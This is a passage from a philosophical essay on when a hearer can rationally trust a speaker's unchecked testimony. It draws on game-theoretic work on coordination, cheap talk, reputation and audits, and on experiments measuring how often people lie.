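The reply shows that Hodgson's conclusion does not follow from his description of the agents. It does not show that the agents will be truthful, because someone could just as consistently add the premise that they always say the opposite of what they believe. Lewis's premise is knowledge about the particular people involved, and they need some source for it.

They need far less of it than Lewis gives them, though. If the walker ignores the stranger, his choice of words makes no difference, so he need only compare the chance that she will believe him with the chance that she will believe the opposite of what he says. If belief is even slightly more likely, he should tell the truth. The walker, however, should take the road on his warning only if she is at least 69 per cent sure that he is telling the truth and not systematically reversing it. But if she knows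 that he thinks she is even slightly more likely to believe him than to believe the opposite, she can work out that he will tell the truth, and then she can rely on him almost completely.

Peter Singer, in a reply to Hodgson also published in 1972, argued from the asymmetry that there is only one way for a statement to be true and many ways for it to be false. Suppose ten buses leave from a stop, only one goes where the hearer wants to go, and the speaker tells her which to take. She is as likely to believe him as not, and if she disbelieves him she picks one of the other nine at random. If he names the right bus, she catches it half the time. If he names a wrong one, she catches the right bus only about one time in eighteen. He should tell the truth as long as there is more than a one in ten chance that she will believe him, and a hearer who can follow this reasoning should believe him.

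This argument is weaker when a question has only two possible answers. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives the example of whether there is a late train out of the city on Monday evenings. A hearer who disbelieves one answer is left with the other, so if she is as likely to disbelieve as to believe what she is told, a lie is as likely as the truth to lead her to the right answer. Singer suggested that any question could be rephrased to allow more answers. According to the handout, one could ask whether there is a late train *and* the moon is made of cheese, but both parties would disregard the extra possibilities and be left with the original two.

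J. L. Mackie also thought that Hodgson had proved too much. In "The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism" (1973), he used simple examples in the style of game theory to argue that act-utilitarians could still cooperate and could approximate truth-telling. He conceded that promises would have only a limited role in their society, but he explained that promises normally help people with different purposes reach a compromise, and people who all want the same thing have less need to compromise.

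### Truth-telling as a convention

The obvious source of an asymmetry for the walker and the stranger is that English speakers have long said "the bridge is down" when a bridge was down. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) had already given a general account of how the past can solve such problems. People who need to coordinate look for an earlier case that resembles the present one, and each expects the others to repeat what worked. The earlier solution may have come from agreement or luck. It works as a precedent because it is salient, meaning that it stands out from the alternatives and everyone can see that it does.

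Allan Gibbard's reply to Hodgson, in his 1971 dissertation, uses the same idea. The tennis players in his example have common knowledge of whether people in their society have kept such agreements. If people have kept them, making an agreement changes what each player expects the other to do, and so changes the expected results of going to the courts.

Salience can solve a coordination problem even when it has no bearing on what anyone wants. In an example from Gauthier's *Coordination* (1975), two people in 1910 have arranged to meet off the 12.5 train from Leicester, and discover too late that there are two such trains, arriving at different London stations. They don't care which station they use. If they consider only their payoffs, they must treat the stations alike, and they will meet only half the time. But the Midland line into St Pancras carries more passengers, and if both know this,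 St Pancras is the obvious place to go.

Gauthier wanted to show that ordinary utility-maximisers could reason their way to coordination. He proposed that rational agents follow a principle of coordination, under which each plays their part in the best equilibrium if there is only one. Where two are equally good, as with the trains, the agents can redescribe their options as seeking the salient outcome or ignoring salience. If both seek it, they are sure to meet, and otherwise they meet half the time, so there is now a single best equilibrium. The same redescription would work for the walker and the stranger, with the usual meanings of English words as the salient feature.

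Sugden objects that the principle of coordination assumes what Hodgson denied. It applies to the players as a group, and an individual maximiser has a reason to follow it only if he expects the others to. Sugden prefers the pragmatic view of the economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced games like the one with the trains. Schelling argued that a theory of rational choice has to produce strategies at least as good as those people find without it. A theory on which the walker and the stranger can only babble fails that test, because its followers would average 7 and two ordinary people would average 9.4.

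Lewis later applied his account to language. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) sets out his conditions for a sentence to mean that p in a population. Speakers ordinarily utter the sentence only if they believe p, and hearers ordinarily come to believe p when they hear it. Members of the population also know this, and expecting it to continue gives them a good reason to keep doing the same.

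Systematic falsehood therefore looks much less strange. Suppose everyone in a population says "the bridge is down" only when they believe it is standing, and they all understand one another. On Lewis's account, the sentence means in their language that the bridge is standing, so they are telling the truth. The payoffs' failure to favour truth over falsehood is then only a failure to favour one language over another. That is no objection to a society of rational agents, because any shared language will do, and the stranger and the walker already have one. The remaining part of Hodgson's problem is the threat of babbling, in which people understand the words but ignore them.

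### Does the past have to be earned?

Piper thinks that Gibbard and Lewis beg the question by assuming the regularity they need to explain. Hodgson asked whether agreements and truth-telling could ever become established among people who openly follow only the act-utilitarian principle. Gibbard answers by supposing that these people have a history of keeping agreements, and Lewis by supposing that they know they are truthful. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper adds that a refutation would have to show that such practices could arise by utilitarian reasoning alone.

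She is right that they could not arise that way, since the table contains three stable patterns and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. But this is a strange standard to apply to an instrumentally rational agent. The walker cannot deduce from her aims that rivers are cold or that rotten planks break, and nobody thinks it irrational of her to use these facts. Being instrumentally rational restricts what she treats as a reason to act, not what she may know. How English speakers use the word "down" is another fact about her surroundings, and it would be just as useful to her if they had adopted the word out of superstition. To act on the stranger's warning, she needs to know that the regularity exists, but not to show that agents like her would have invented it.

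A better version of Piper's objection concerns whether the regularity would last. John Rawls suggested to her that people who become act-utilitarians might keep their old rules of thumb, such as telling the truth. In the chapter *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she replies that the old rules had good results partly because most people followed them for reasons that were not utilitarian. Once everyone has converted, and everyone knows it, those reasons are gone. Each person will then follow a rule only when doing so has the best results, so she concludes that people have to suspend expectations based on past conduct.

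The premise seems correct, but the conclusion is too strong. If people used to tell the truth because they thought lying was wrong, and have stopped thinking so, their past truthfulness is weaker evidence of what they will do next. But it would be worthless only if the stranger thought the walker exactly as likely to believe the opposite of what the stranger says as to believe him. Both grew up speaking English, neither has ever met anyone who systematically reversed it, and conversion to act-utilitarianism has given nobody a motive to start. The walker is therefore still slightly more likely to believe the stranger than to believe the opposite, and since they both know this, the stranger has enough reason to tell the truth.

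Piper also argues that the agents have more than two options. The tennis players could go to the courts or stay at home, but they could also walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand, and they cannot narrow the list because they have no basis for predicting one another. This objection is unconvincing for tennis. A headstand is no use to either player even if the other expects it, so they can rule it out without predicting anything. The objection is much stronger for words. Without a shared language, any noise the stranger makes could mean anything, and the payoffs don't help the walker interpret it. Hodgson's circle is therefore a serious problem for rational agents who have no common history, but a fairly small one for agents who do.

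Even agents without a history might acquire one. Gibbard proposed that newly converted act-utilitarians would keep some agreements for their "teaching effect", to show others what to expect. Hodgson had denied that keeping an agreement could give anyone a reason to expect the same again. Piper considers this denial a tactical error and thinks he should have said that no act whose value depends on being expected could be performed in the first place.

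Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, identifies the fault in a parallel argument of Hodgson's about punishment. In the argument, everyone knows that a dictator, Rex, is an act-utilitarian who would punish only to deter. If there is a last possible occasion for crime, punishing a crime then would deter nobody, so Rex won't do it. Since everyone knows this, punishing a crime on the occasion before would deter nobody either, and so on back to the start. Regan points out that each step assumes that people would not change their expectations if Rex did punish someone. Hodgson has given no reason to think that Rex should refrain from punishing unless expectations cannot change, in which case punishment achieves nothing and a utilitarian is right to avoid it.

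The same reply applies to the stranger if people will use the path again and remember what happened. Babbling even makes learning easy, because a walker who ignores a warning goes on to the river and sees whether it was true. The stranger loses nothing by telling the truth to a walker who won't listen, and if she later reports that he was right, the next walker has some evidence. People could also learn to understand a stranger who consistently said the opposite of the truth, so this kind of learning can end babbling without guaranteeing that people settle on English.

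### Co-operating with whoever else is co-operating

Regan defends act-utilitarianism against Hodgson, but he thinks it has a deeper defect. In each of the three stable patterns, both parties do what act-utilitarianism requires, because neither could produce a better result alone. Perfect obedience to the principle can therefore produce the best result but does not guarantee it. Regan calls a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they could produce together, given what everyone else does. He proves that, roughly, no theory can be adaptable if it just tells each agent to do whichever act meets some description, so the defect is general.

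His alternative also regulates how agents decide. Each ought to co-operate "with whoever else is co-operating" to produce the best results, given the behaviour of those who are not. An agent starts out willing to take part in a joint effort. She works out who else is willing and understands the situation, and how the rest will behave. Then she identifies the best plan for the group of co-operators and does her part in it. If nobody else is available, she is a group of one and does whatever is best in the circumstances, exactly as an act-utilitarian would.

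If the walker and the stranger both follow this procedure and recognise each other as co-operators, they will not babble, because babbling is not their best joint plan. This is the proposal's main addition to Lewis's account, which needs a regularity in recurring situations. Regan's agents can co-operate in a situation that has never arisen before. They still need help to choose between truth and its reverse, since both plans average 9.4, but they can use their shared language for that.

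The hard part is for the walker and the stranger to recognize each other as co-operators. Whether he counts as one depends partly on whether he has identified her as one, which depends on whether she has identified him. This looks like Hodgson's circle. Two willing people who each take the other to be unwilling may both do the best they can separately and still fail to co-operate. Regan answers the charge of circularity by constructing a decision procedure that each agent can complete in a finite number of steps, whatever the others do. An agent who follows it needs to know only that each of the other co-operators will act on his own conclusions about the best plan, so she does not have to predict their acts in detail.

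That shows this kind of co-operation is logically possible, but not that an instrumentally rational agent has a reason to adopt it. A strict instrumentalist asks which of her own acts will do most for her aims, given what others will do. Regan's agent asks which plan would be best for the group. Sugden calls this second approach team reasoning, describes Hodgson as one of its founders, and thinks rational agents can use it. The instrumentalist can go along with it when she expects the other person to do so, but then her reason comes from that expectation.

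Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, describes someone in this position. Henry wants to do as much good as he can, and his advisers tell him to earn money and give it to charity, because political reform would need many people's efforts and is unlikely to succeed. He then notices that reform is unlikely partly because so many of his able and well-meaning contemporaries have taken the same advice. It would be best for him to reason collectively if the others are going to, and otherwise to give to charity. So choosing between the two ways of reasoning is itself a coordination problem.

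The walker's decision is easier than Henry's, because she has to predict only one person and has plenty of experience with people who give directions. But she has also been assuming that the stranger shares her aims. If she is unsure of that, his assurance that he only wants her to get home won't help, because a man who wanted to keep her off the path would say the same.

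## What can a hearer learn from a speaker who wants something different?

If a man would say anything to keep the walker off the path, his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he would say the same thing whether or not it was true. She learns nothing from it, however well he knows the bridge. Most speakers with purposes of their own also want some of what the hearer wants, so the hearer can learn from them even if they lie whenever it benefits them.

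Game theorists call this kind of testimony cheap talk: messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate two extremes with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. An employer who thinks the two equally likely must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and wants the job to match her ability. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she wants a match too, so she can tell the truth. If instead the demanding job pays better and the employer can hardly tell how well she does it, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer should ignore her.

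Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Sally's claim passes this test in the first case and fails it in the second. To apply the test, the employer needs to know what Sally wants but doesn't need to believe she is honest.

### When the speaker wants a little more

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases between these extremes. Their model is still the standard one, and researchers have recently used it to test language models as well as people.

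Suppose the warden of a mountain hut knows how bad the weather on the ridge will be, as a number t from 0 (mild) to 1 (dreadful). A walker, who thinks every value of t equally likely, has to choose how heavy a pack to carry, also from 0 to 1. She wants its weight to equal t, since too little will leave her cold and too much will slow her down. The warden would like her to carry t + b, because he is the one who goes out at night to look for people. The bias b is fixed, and both of them know it. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the weight she carries and the weight they wanted her to carry.

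An exact forecast from the speaker is no use to the hearer, because he can offset any correction she makes to it. Suppose b is 0.12 and t is 0.4. If she takes his figure at face value, he will say 0.52, and she will carry the amount he wants. If she realizes this and subtracts 0.12, he will say 0.64, and she will still carry 0.52.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a claim can be meaningful without being precise, so the speaker may still be able to tell the hearer something. If she sorts whatever he says into "mild" or "rough", he can exaggerate only by a large amount, which may be more than he wants.

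Say that he calls the weather mild when t is below some value x and rough when it is above. After "mild", she knows only that t is between 0 and x, so she does best to carry x/2. After "rough", she does best to carry (1 + x)/2. He will keep to this pattern only if he doesn't mind which word he uses when t is exactly x. The weight he wants at that point, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

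x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + 1/4

x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.12, the dividing line is at 0.26. She carries 0.13 after "mild" and 0.63 after "rough". When t is 0.26, he wants her to carry 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. When t is 0.2, he wants her to carry 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so self-interest alone leads him to say "mild", which is true.

She also learns more from "mild" than from "rough", because "mild" narrows the weather down to about a quarter of the scale, while "rough" leaves almost three quarters open. The warden is biased towards caution, and his reports are most precise when they go against that bias.

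Smaller biases allow more than two words. The same reasoning at every dividing line makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1 for the intervals to fit on the scale. The table gives the largest number of intervals for several biases. Its last column compares the walker's average squared error with the average if she heard nothing.

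| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of each interval, from mild to dreadful | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | rising from 0.02 to 0.26 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.33, 0.65 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Even a bias of one hundredth of the scale limits the warden to seven distinct messages. At one quarter of the scale, the "mild" interval shrinks to nothing and he cannot tell her anything. This limit is surprisingly low, because the two still agree that worse weather calls for a heavier pack.

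The vagueness hurts the warden too. His average loss is always the walker's plus b², so with b = 0.12 he loses about 0.050 on average and she loses 0.035. If he were incapable of exaggerating and she knew it, she would lose nothing and he would lose only 0.014. He would give up the power to lie to her if he could, but he can't give it up just by saying that he has.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that patterns of this kind exist, and repaired it without changing the theorem. The model's assumptions are a more serious limitation. The table gives only upper limits, because babbling is stable at every bias. The model also requires the walker to know b, which is a strong assumption when she has just met the man.

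She can still learn from the warden if she is unsure of his bias, though. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he has a bias of 0.12 or that he is an alarmist who wants every pack as heavy as possible and always says "rough". By the same equations, the moderate warden now says "mild" when t is below about 0.20. She carries 0.10 after "mild" and 0.55 after "rough", against 0.50 if she had heard nothing. The possibility that he is an alarmist makes his warnings much less informative, but not his reassurances, since an alarmist never gives any.

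### What a speaker may prefer not to say

Farrell and Rabin give an example in which the speaker and hearer probably would not settle on the most informative pattern that the incentives allow. This time Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The employer can hire her for the first task, hire her for the second, or hire her as a manager and let her choose. If she is hired for the right task, she gets 2 and the employer gets 5. If she is hired for the wrong task, she gets 1 and the employer gets −2. If she is hired as a manager, both get 3.

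Sally would never lie about which task is the right one, since she prefers being hired for the right task to being hired for the wrong one. There is a stable pattern in which she reveals it, but the employer then doesn't need a manager, and she gets 2 instead of 3. She would rather say "I won't tell you until you hire me". The pattern is stable only if the employer interprets that sentence, and every other sentence she might say, as code for one task or the other. People who share a language don't interpret each other like that. So Sally keeps quiet, and the employer makes her the manager, because guessing between the tasks would bring an average of only 1.5.

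A hearer therefore cannot count on learning everything that a speaker has no motive to lie about.

### "I will if you will"

In the cases so far, the speaker knew a fact that was settled before anyone spoke. But people also talk about what they are going to do. When they do, the hearer has to consider as well that her beliefs may affect what the speaker does.

Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together and can choose among several restaurants. Susan says she is going to a particular one. Roberto can safely go there because her claim is both self-signalling and self-committing. It is self-signalling because she would not want him there if she were going somewhere else. It is also self-committing because being believed gives her a reason to do what she said, since she wants to be where she thinks he will be.

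In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Suppose Susan and Roberto are business partners, and each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the idle one gets 8. Susan gains 2 from Roberto's effort whatever she does, so she wants him to believe her promise even when it is false. She also gains 1 by being idle whatever he does, so she has no reason to keep it.

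In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann found an intermediate case. Two hunters must each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope would both like to hunt stag together, and each would hunt stag if she were sure the other would. Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." The claim is self-committing. But even if Artemis secretly means to hunt rabbits, she prefers that Calliope hunt stag, because she gets 8 if she has the rabbits to herself and 7 if they both hunt them. She would therefore say the same thing whatever she planned. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 1998, *Pre-Play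 Communication and Credibility*).

In the terms used for the walker, the likelihood ratio of Artemis's announcement is 1. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Artemis will. If she was less sure than that beforehand, an uninformative announcement can't make her sure enough.

Farrell and Rabin find this argument strong but suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway. They note that competition law discourages rivals from talking to each other about prices, although "you cut your output and I'll cut mine" has the same weakness as Artemis's promise. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether Artemis decides before or after she speaks. If she has already decided, Aumann's argument is compelling. But if she decides afterwards, she will consider whether Calliope believed her, and if she is confident enough that Calliope did, she does best to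 hunt the stag, as she said she would.

This reply is incomplete because whether Artemis keeps her word and whether Calliope believes her depend on each other, as in Hodgson's circle. It does show that Aumann treats Artemis's plan as a fact to be discovered, like the state of a bridge, when she may not have decided yet.

### Testing Aumann's argument

Charness tested this with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round, for small sums of money, in three versions of Aumann's game. In the versions with messages, one member of each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to say which option they intended to choose. The risky option, which corresponds to hunting stag, was worth choosing only for someone who was at least two-thirds sure that the other player would choose it too in the mildest version, and seven-eighths sure in the harshest.

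With no messages, players chose the risky option 35 per cent of the time. When speakers sent a message before choosing, they announced the risky option 95 per cent of the time. They kept their word 94 per cent of the time, and hearers followed them equally often. When everyone knew that the speaker had chosen before writing the message, speakers still announced the risky option 82 per cent of the time, but only a little over half of them had chosen it. In that condition, some groups cooperated almost always and others almost never.

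Charness also had students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips of paper, to test whether people felt bound by anything they had written down. They evidently did not, since about four-fifths of speakers announced that they would cooperate and only roughly one in ten of those did.

Charness's counts also suggest that the messages worked mostly by changing what the speakers went on to do. Among speakers who wrote first and chose later, 296 of the 300 who took the risky option had announced it, as had 19 of the 30 who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Among speakers who chose first, the figures were 84 of 85 and 63 of 95, a ratio of about 1.5. So in both conditions Aumann was nearly right that an announcement does little to separate the people who mean it from those who don't. But far more speakers took the risky option when they wrote first (91 per cent) than when they chose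 first (47 per cent).

If Calliope knows that Artemis has yet to decide, and that people in that position follow through 94 per cent of the time, she should hunt stag. If Artemis has already decided, and has laid her rabbit snares or left them at home, the same words are not enough. Calliope should be careful with the 94 per cent figure, though. Charness reports a similar experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, in which both players sent messages at once by computer. There 81 per cent of messages announced the risky option, but players chose it only 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, players chose it 19 per cent of the time, so talk still helped, but a hearer in that experiment would have been unwise to rely on a message.

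### How often people lie when it pays

The models assume that speakers tell the truth only when it is to their advantage. Farrell and Rabin make this assumption, but remark that real people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests.

In Uri Gneezy's deception experiments (2005), one student, the speaker, knew how each of two options would divide some money between the two players. The other, the hearer, saw only a message from the speaker saying which option would earn the hearer more, and then chose. When a successful lie gained the speaker $1 and cost the hearer $1, 36 per cent of speakers lied. When the same $1 gain cost the hearer $10, only 17 per cent lied. When the lie gained the speaker $10 and cost the hearer $10, 52 per cent lied. Hearers never learned the amounts, and 78 per cent followed the message.

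So a message was true 64 per cent of the time in the first version, 83 per cent in the second and 48 per cent in the third, where it was no more reliable than chance. People evidently weigh what they would gain by lying against the harm it would do.

Cai and Wang tested a version of the warden's problem in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, final version 2006). The speaker saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The hearer then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The hearer earned most by matching the secret number, while the speaker earned most if the hearer overshot it by a known amount. UCLA students played for money through computer terminals, and no two were paired more than once.

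Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Sobel and Crawford's model predicts, but they remained more informative than predicted. With a bias of 4, the only stable pattern is babbling, so there should have been no correlation between the secret number and the message, but the correlation was 0.39. Even players who went through 31 rounds showed no trend towards the prediction.

The next table shows the actual values for which the speaker sent each message at that bias. A hearer who learned nothing from the messages would expect an average of 5 after each one.

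| Message | Times sent | Average secret number | Average choice by hearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Many speakers added 4 to the truth. Of the 80 who said "5", 35 had seen a 1. This naive lie works only on a hearer who takes it at face value, and anyone who expects it can infer the truth from it.

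Hearers failed to exploit this. They earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 that the theory predicts for someone who ignores every message and always chooses 5, because they believed too much of what they were told. The messages were still good evidence. A hearer who knew the frequencies that Cai and Wang report, and chose 2 after "1", 3 after "3" or "5", 4 after "7" and 6 after "9", would have earned about 77.

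Speakers reveal more than is good for them, and Cai and Wang think much of this comes from shallow reasoning. Some speakers tell the truth, some lie on the assumption that hearers are trusting, and a few think a step further. About three-quarters of the players fitted one of these types or its counterpart among hearers. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that players in Taiwan were also more truthful than the theory predicts, but behaved more as predicted when the game was simpler, which is consistent with limited reasoning. The finding that speakers reveal too much is well established. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of such experiments show that divergent interests reduce communication, as predicted, but give little or no support for the predicted intervals. Speakers exaggerate by adding something to the truth,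 which lets hearers infer more than the theory predicts.

Some speakers also tell the truth out of conscience. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) pooled 90 studies in which 44,390 people in 47 countries rolled a die or tossed a coin in private, reported the result and received more money for a higher report. Nobody could catch an individual in a lie, but the researchers could compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is what an honest group would report and 1 is what a group would report if everyone claimed the highest payment, the average was 0.234. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The amount at stake ranged from a few cents to $50 and made almost no difference.

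Suppose that people are paid for reporting heads on a coin toss, and that the group reports exactly at the average. About 23 per cent of those who tossed tails would then say "heads". If everyone who tossed heads also says "heads", the likelihood ratio of that report is about 4.3, and hearing it should raise a hearer's probability of heads from 50 to 81 per cent. Under a theory in which speakers are purely self-interested, the ratio would be 1.

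Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. The explanations that fit the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In one experiment, people drew from an urn in which the researchers varied the share of winning draws. When they raised that share from 10 to 60 per cent, which made a false claim to have won more plausible, the proportion of people who lied to claim a win rose by almost 30 percentage points.

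### How far the walker can rely on this

These results give the walker some reason to expect truth even from a stranger who would gain by deceiving her, but they don't give her a single figure to apply. She should turn back only if the likelihood ratio is at least 2.25. The rate of lying in the first version of Gneezy's experiment implies a ratio of about 1.8, which is too low, and the rate in the second implies about 4.9, which is high enough. The speaker gained the same amount by lying in both versions, so it matters whether he can see how much a false report would harm her. The urn experiment suggests that a stranger with something to gain may also be more likely to invent a broken bridge after a night of heavy rain, when she would find it easy to believe.

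Other kinds of experiment show the same dependence on circumstances. Abeler and colleagues left out games in which a speaker tries to influence a hearer, to isolate people's feelings about lying. *The truth about lies* (2019) covers 565 experiments, including such games as well as die rolls, coin tosses and puzzles that people mark for themselves. Ralph Hertwig of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development said of the results that dishonesty varies systematically with the situation and is not simply a trait of individuals.

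In all these experiments, the experimenters also asked people to report a die roll or send a message, whereas the stranger on the path chose to speak to the walker. If he is one of the many people who warn others out of kindness, his word is more reliable than the experiments suggest. But people who make a living by deceiving strangers also choose whom to approach, and they are rare among students who sign up for a study. How people behave with $50 at stake is weak evidence of what such deceivers will do for much more.

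The experiments also don't justify trusting a speaker who lacks the traits that produced their results. Conscience, concern for appearances and clumsy lying make human testimony more informative than the theory predicts. From a speaker with none of these traits, the walker can learn only which of the warden's intervals the truth lies in. If the speaker's bias is large enough, there is only one interval and the walker learns nothing.

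## What can make a speaker's unchecked word credible?

The stranger on the path speaks to the walker only once, so she can judge him only by what she knows of strangers in general. Suppose instead that the man who says the bridge is down keeps an inn on the road. He makes 6 from each walker who takes the road, so he wants her to believe the bridge is down whether or not it is. But she has dealt with him before and will again, she can sometimes find out if he lied, and she can ask other people.

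### A record of telling the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a hearer who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker can show that he is reliable only through his actions, and he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

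An enemy can build the same reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes Sobel's game, in which a speaker whose interests oppose the hearer's sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. In the Second World War, German counter-intelligence took over part of a Soviet spy network and kept its radios on the air. At first it sent Moscow accurate and important information, apparently so that Moscow would still believe the network when a false report could do real damage.

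A simplified case shows how far a hearer can protect herself. Suppose an intelligence officer thinks a new source is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. The source will report on a small matter and then on a large one, and after each report she learns whether it was true. An enemy gains 1 if she acts on a lie about the small matter and 20 if she acts on a lie about the large one. She will act on his word about the large matter only if she is at least 80 per cent sure he is a friend.

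If every enemy told the truth about the small matter, a true report would leave her only 50 per cent confident that the source was a friend. She would then ignore the source on the large matter, so an enemy would do better to lie at once and gain 1. If every enemy lied about the small matter, a true report would prove that the source was a friend, so an enemy could gain 20 by telling the truth first and lying later. The stable pattern is for enemies to tell the truth about the small matter a quarter of the time. A true report is evidence of friendship only because enemies sometimes lie early. Its likelihood ratio is 4, which raises her confidence to exactly 80 per cent and makes her indifferent between acting on the second report and ignoring it. If she acts on it one time in 20, an enemy gains an average of 1 whether he lies early or waits.

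More generally, if a friend always tells the truth and an enemy tells it with probability t on some occasion, a true statement on that occasion has a likelihood ratio of 1/t. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the innkeeper is her friend. He has correctly told her the time, the day of the week and the way to the church a hundred times. An enemy would have gained nothing by lying about these things, so t is 1 and her estimate should stay at 20 per cent. But suppose he has also correctly told her on five occasions that the bridge was sound, when an enemy would have lied half the time to send her past the inn. Those five statements multiply her odds by 32, from 1:4 to 8:1, which raises the probability to 89 per cent.

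The hundred idle truths have some value because they show that he is well informed, and a well-meaning man who is usually mistaken would be no use to her. But they are no evidence of his motives. The five better ones also do little to rule out an innkeeper who hopes to sell her a worthless share in the inn. Such a man would happily give up 6 a few times to look honest, so t is close to 1 for him even on days when the bridge is the subject.

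A speaker's record is also harder to interpret when friends can make honest mistakes. Morris notes that Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's game to speakers whose information is imperfect. In such a game, one false report no longer proves that the speaker is an enemy. If friends are wrong a tenth of the time and enemies say something false half the time, a false report divides the odds that the speaker is a friend by 5, and about three true reports restore them. An enemy can therefore lie and later regain credibility by making true reports.

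*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows how growing stakes can keep communication truthful. In its model, it is the hearer who may have a hidden motive. For example, a retailer who gets price recommendations from a better-informed manufacturer may have aims of its own. The manufacturer reports truthfully as long as the retailer has always acted as the manufacturer would wish. A retailer with other aims is tempted to use the information for itself, but it will then get no more. When the conflict of interest may be large, the stakes have to start small and grow, so that the next decision is always worth waiting for. With the paper's payoffs, if the retailer's bias is as large as the gap between the two possible states of the market, each decision has to matter about four times as much as the one before.

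Starting with small decisions is a good way to get honest behaviour early in a relationship, because the retailer always has more to lose later. This stops being true at the last decision, which is also the largest, so the retailer is still tempted to be dishonest then.

### Occasional checks

A walker who cannot wait for a long record can sometimes climb the hill and look at the bridge. Suppose she does this with probability c after the innkeeper says it is down, and that a climb always exposes a lie. An undetected lie gains him g. A detected one costs him F, perhaps because the walkers' club stops sending people to his inn. If the bridge is sound and the truth gains him nothing, lying does not pay as long as

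(1 − c)g ≤ cF

c ≥ g/(g + F)

With g = 6 and F = 24, she needs to check at least 20 per cent of his warnings. She can also rely on the 80 per cent she leaves unchecked, because he did not know which ones she would check. If a climb exposed a lie only half the time, she would have to climb twice as often. The required rate also rises with his gain from lying, to 50 per cent if he gains 24 and 80 per cent if he gains 96. A hearer who checks small and large matters equally often therefore invites the kind of speaker that Sobel describes.

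But a walker who is sure that the threat of checks has made him honest has no reason to climb the hill, and if she stops climbing, he can start lying again. Unless she has committed herself to checking or enjoys the view, they settle into a pattern in which he lies just often enough to make checking worth her while. After a warning, she takes the road unless she checks, so finding the bridge sound raises her payoff by 6, from 4 to 10. If climbing lowers her payoff by 3, it is worthwhile only when the chance that he is lying is at least one half. The bridge is still down one day in ten, and he always says so when it is.

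| Cost of a climb | How often he says "down" when the bridge is sound | Likelihood ratio of his warning | Probability that the bridge is down after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 time in 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 time in 27 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 time in 81 | 81 | 0.90 |

In every row, she climbs to check a fifth of the innkeeper's warnings, because at that rate lying gains him nothing on average. An easier climb makes him more honest without making her climb more often. Even in the first row, his warning is four times as strong as the 2.25 she needs to turn back, so she should take the road whenever she does not check. If she could never check, he would always say "down", and she would learn nothing from him.

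In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, messages are cheap talk only if lying costs nothing, and any positive cost makes the model one of costly signalling. By that standard, his unchecked warning stopped being cheap talk when the club began sending people elsewhere. It can still be bare testimony, because bareness depends on what the hearer has been given, and on most days the walker has only his assertion. Whether it is bare seems best decided by where F comes from. If a licensing board would fine him, his word carries an enforceable guarantee and is not bare. If people would only stop believing him, his word is bare testimony because nobody has guaranteed it, even though he has something to lose. An instrumentally rational walker can use the same arithmetic in both cases.

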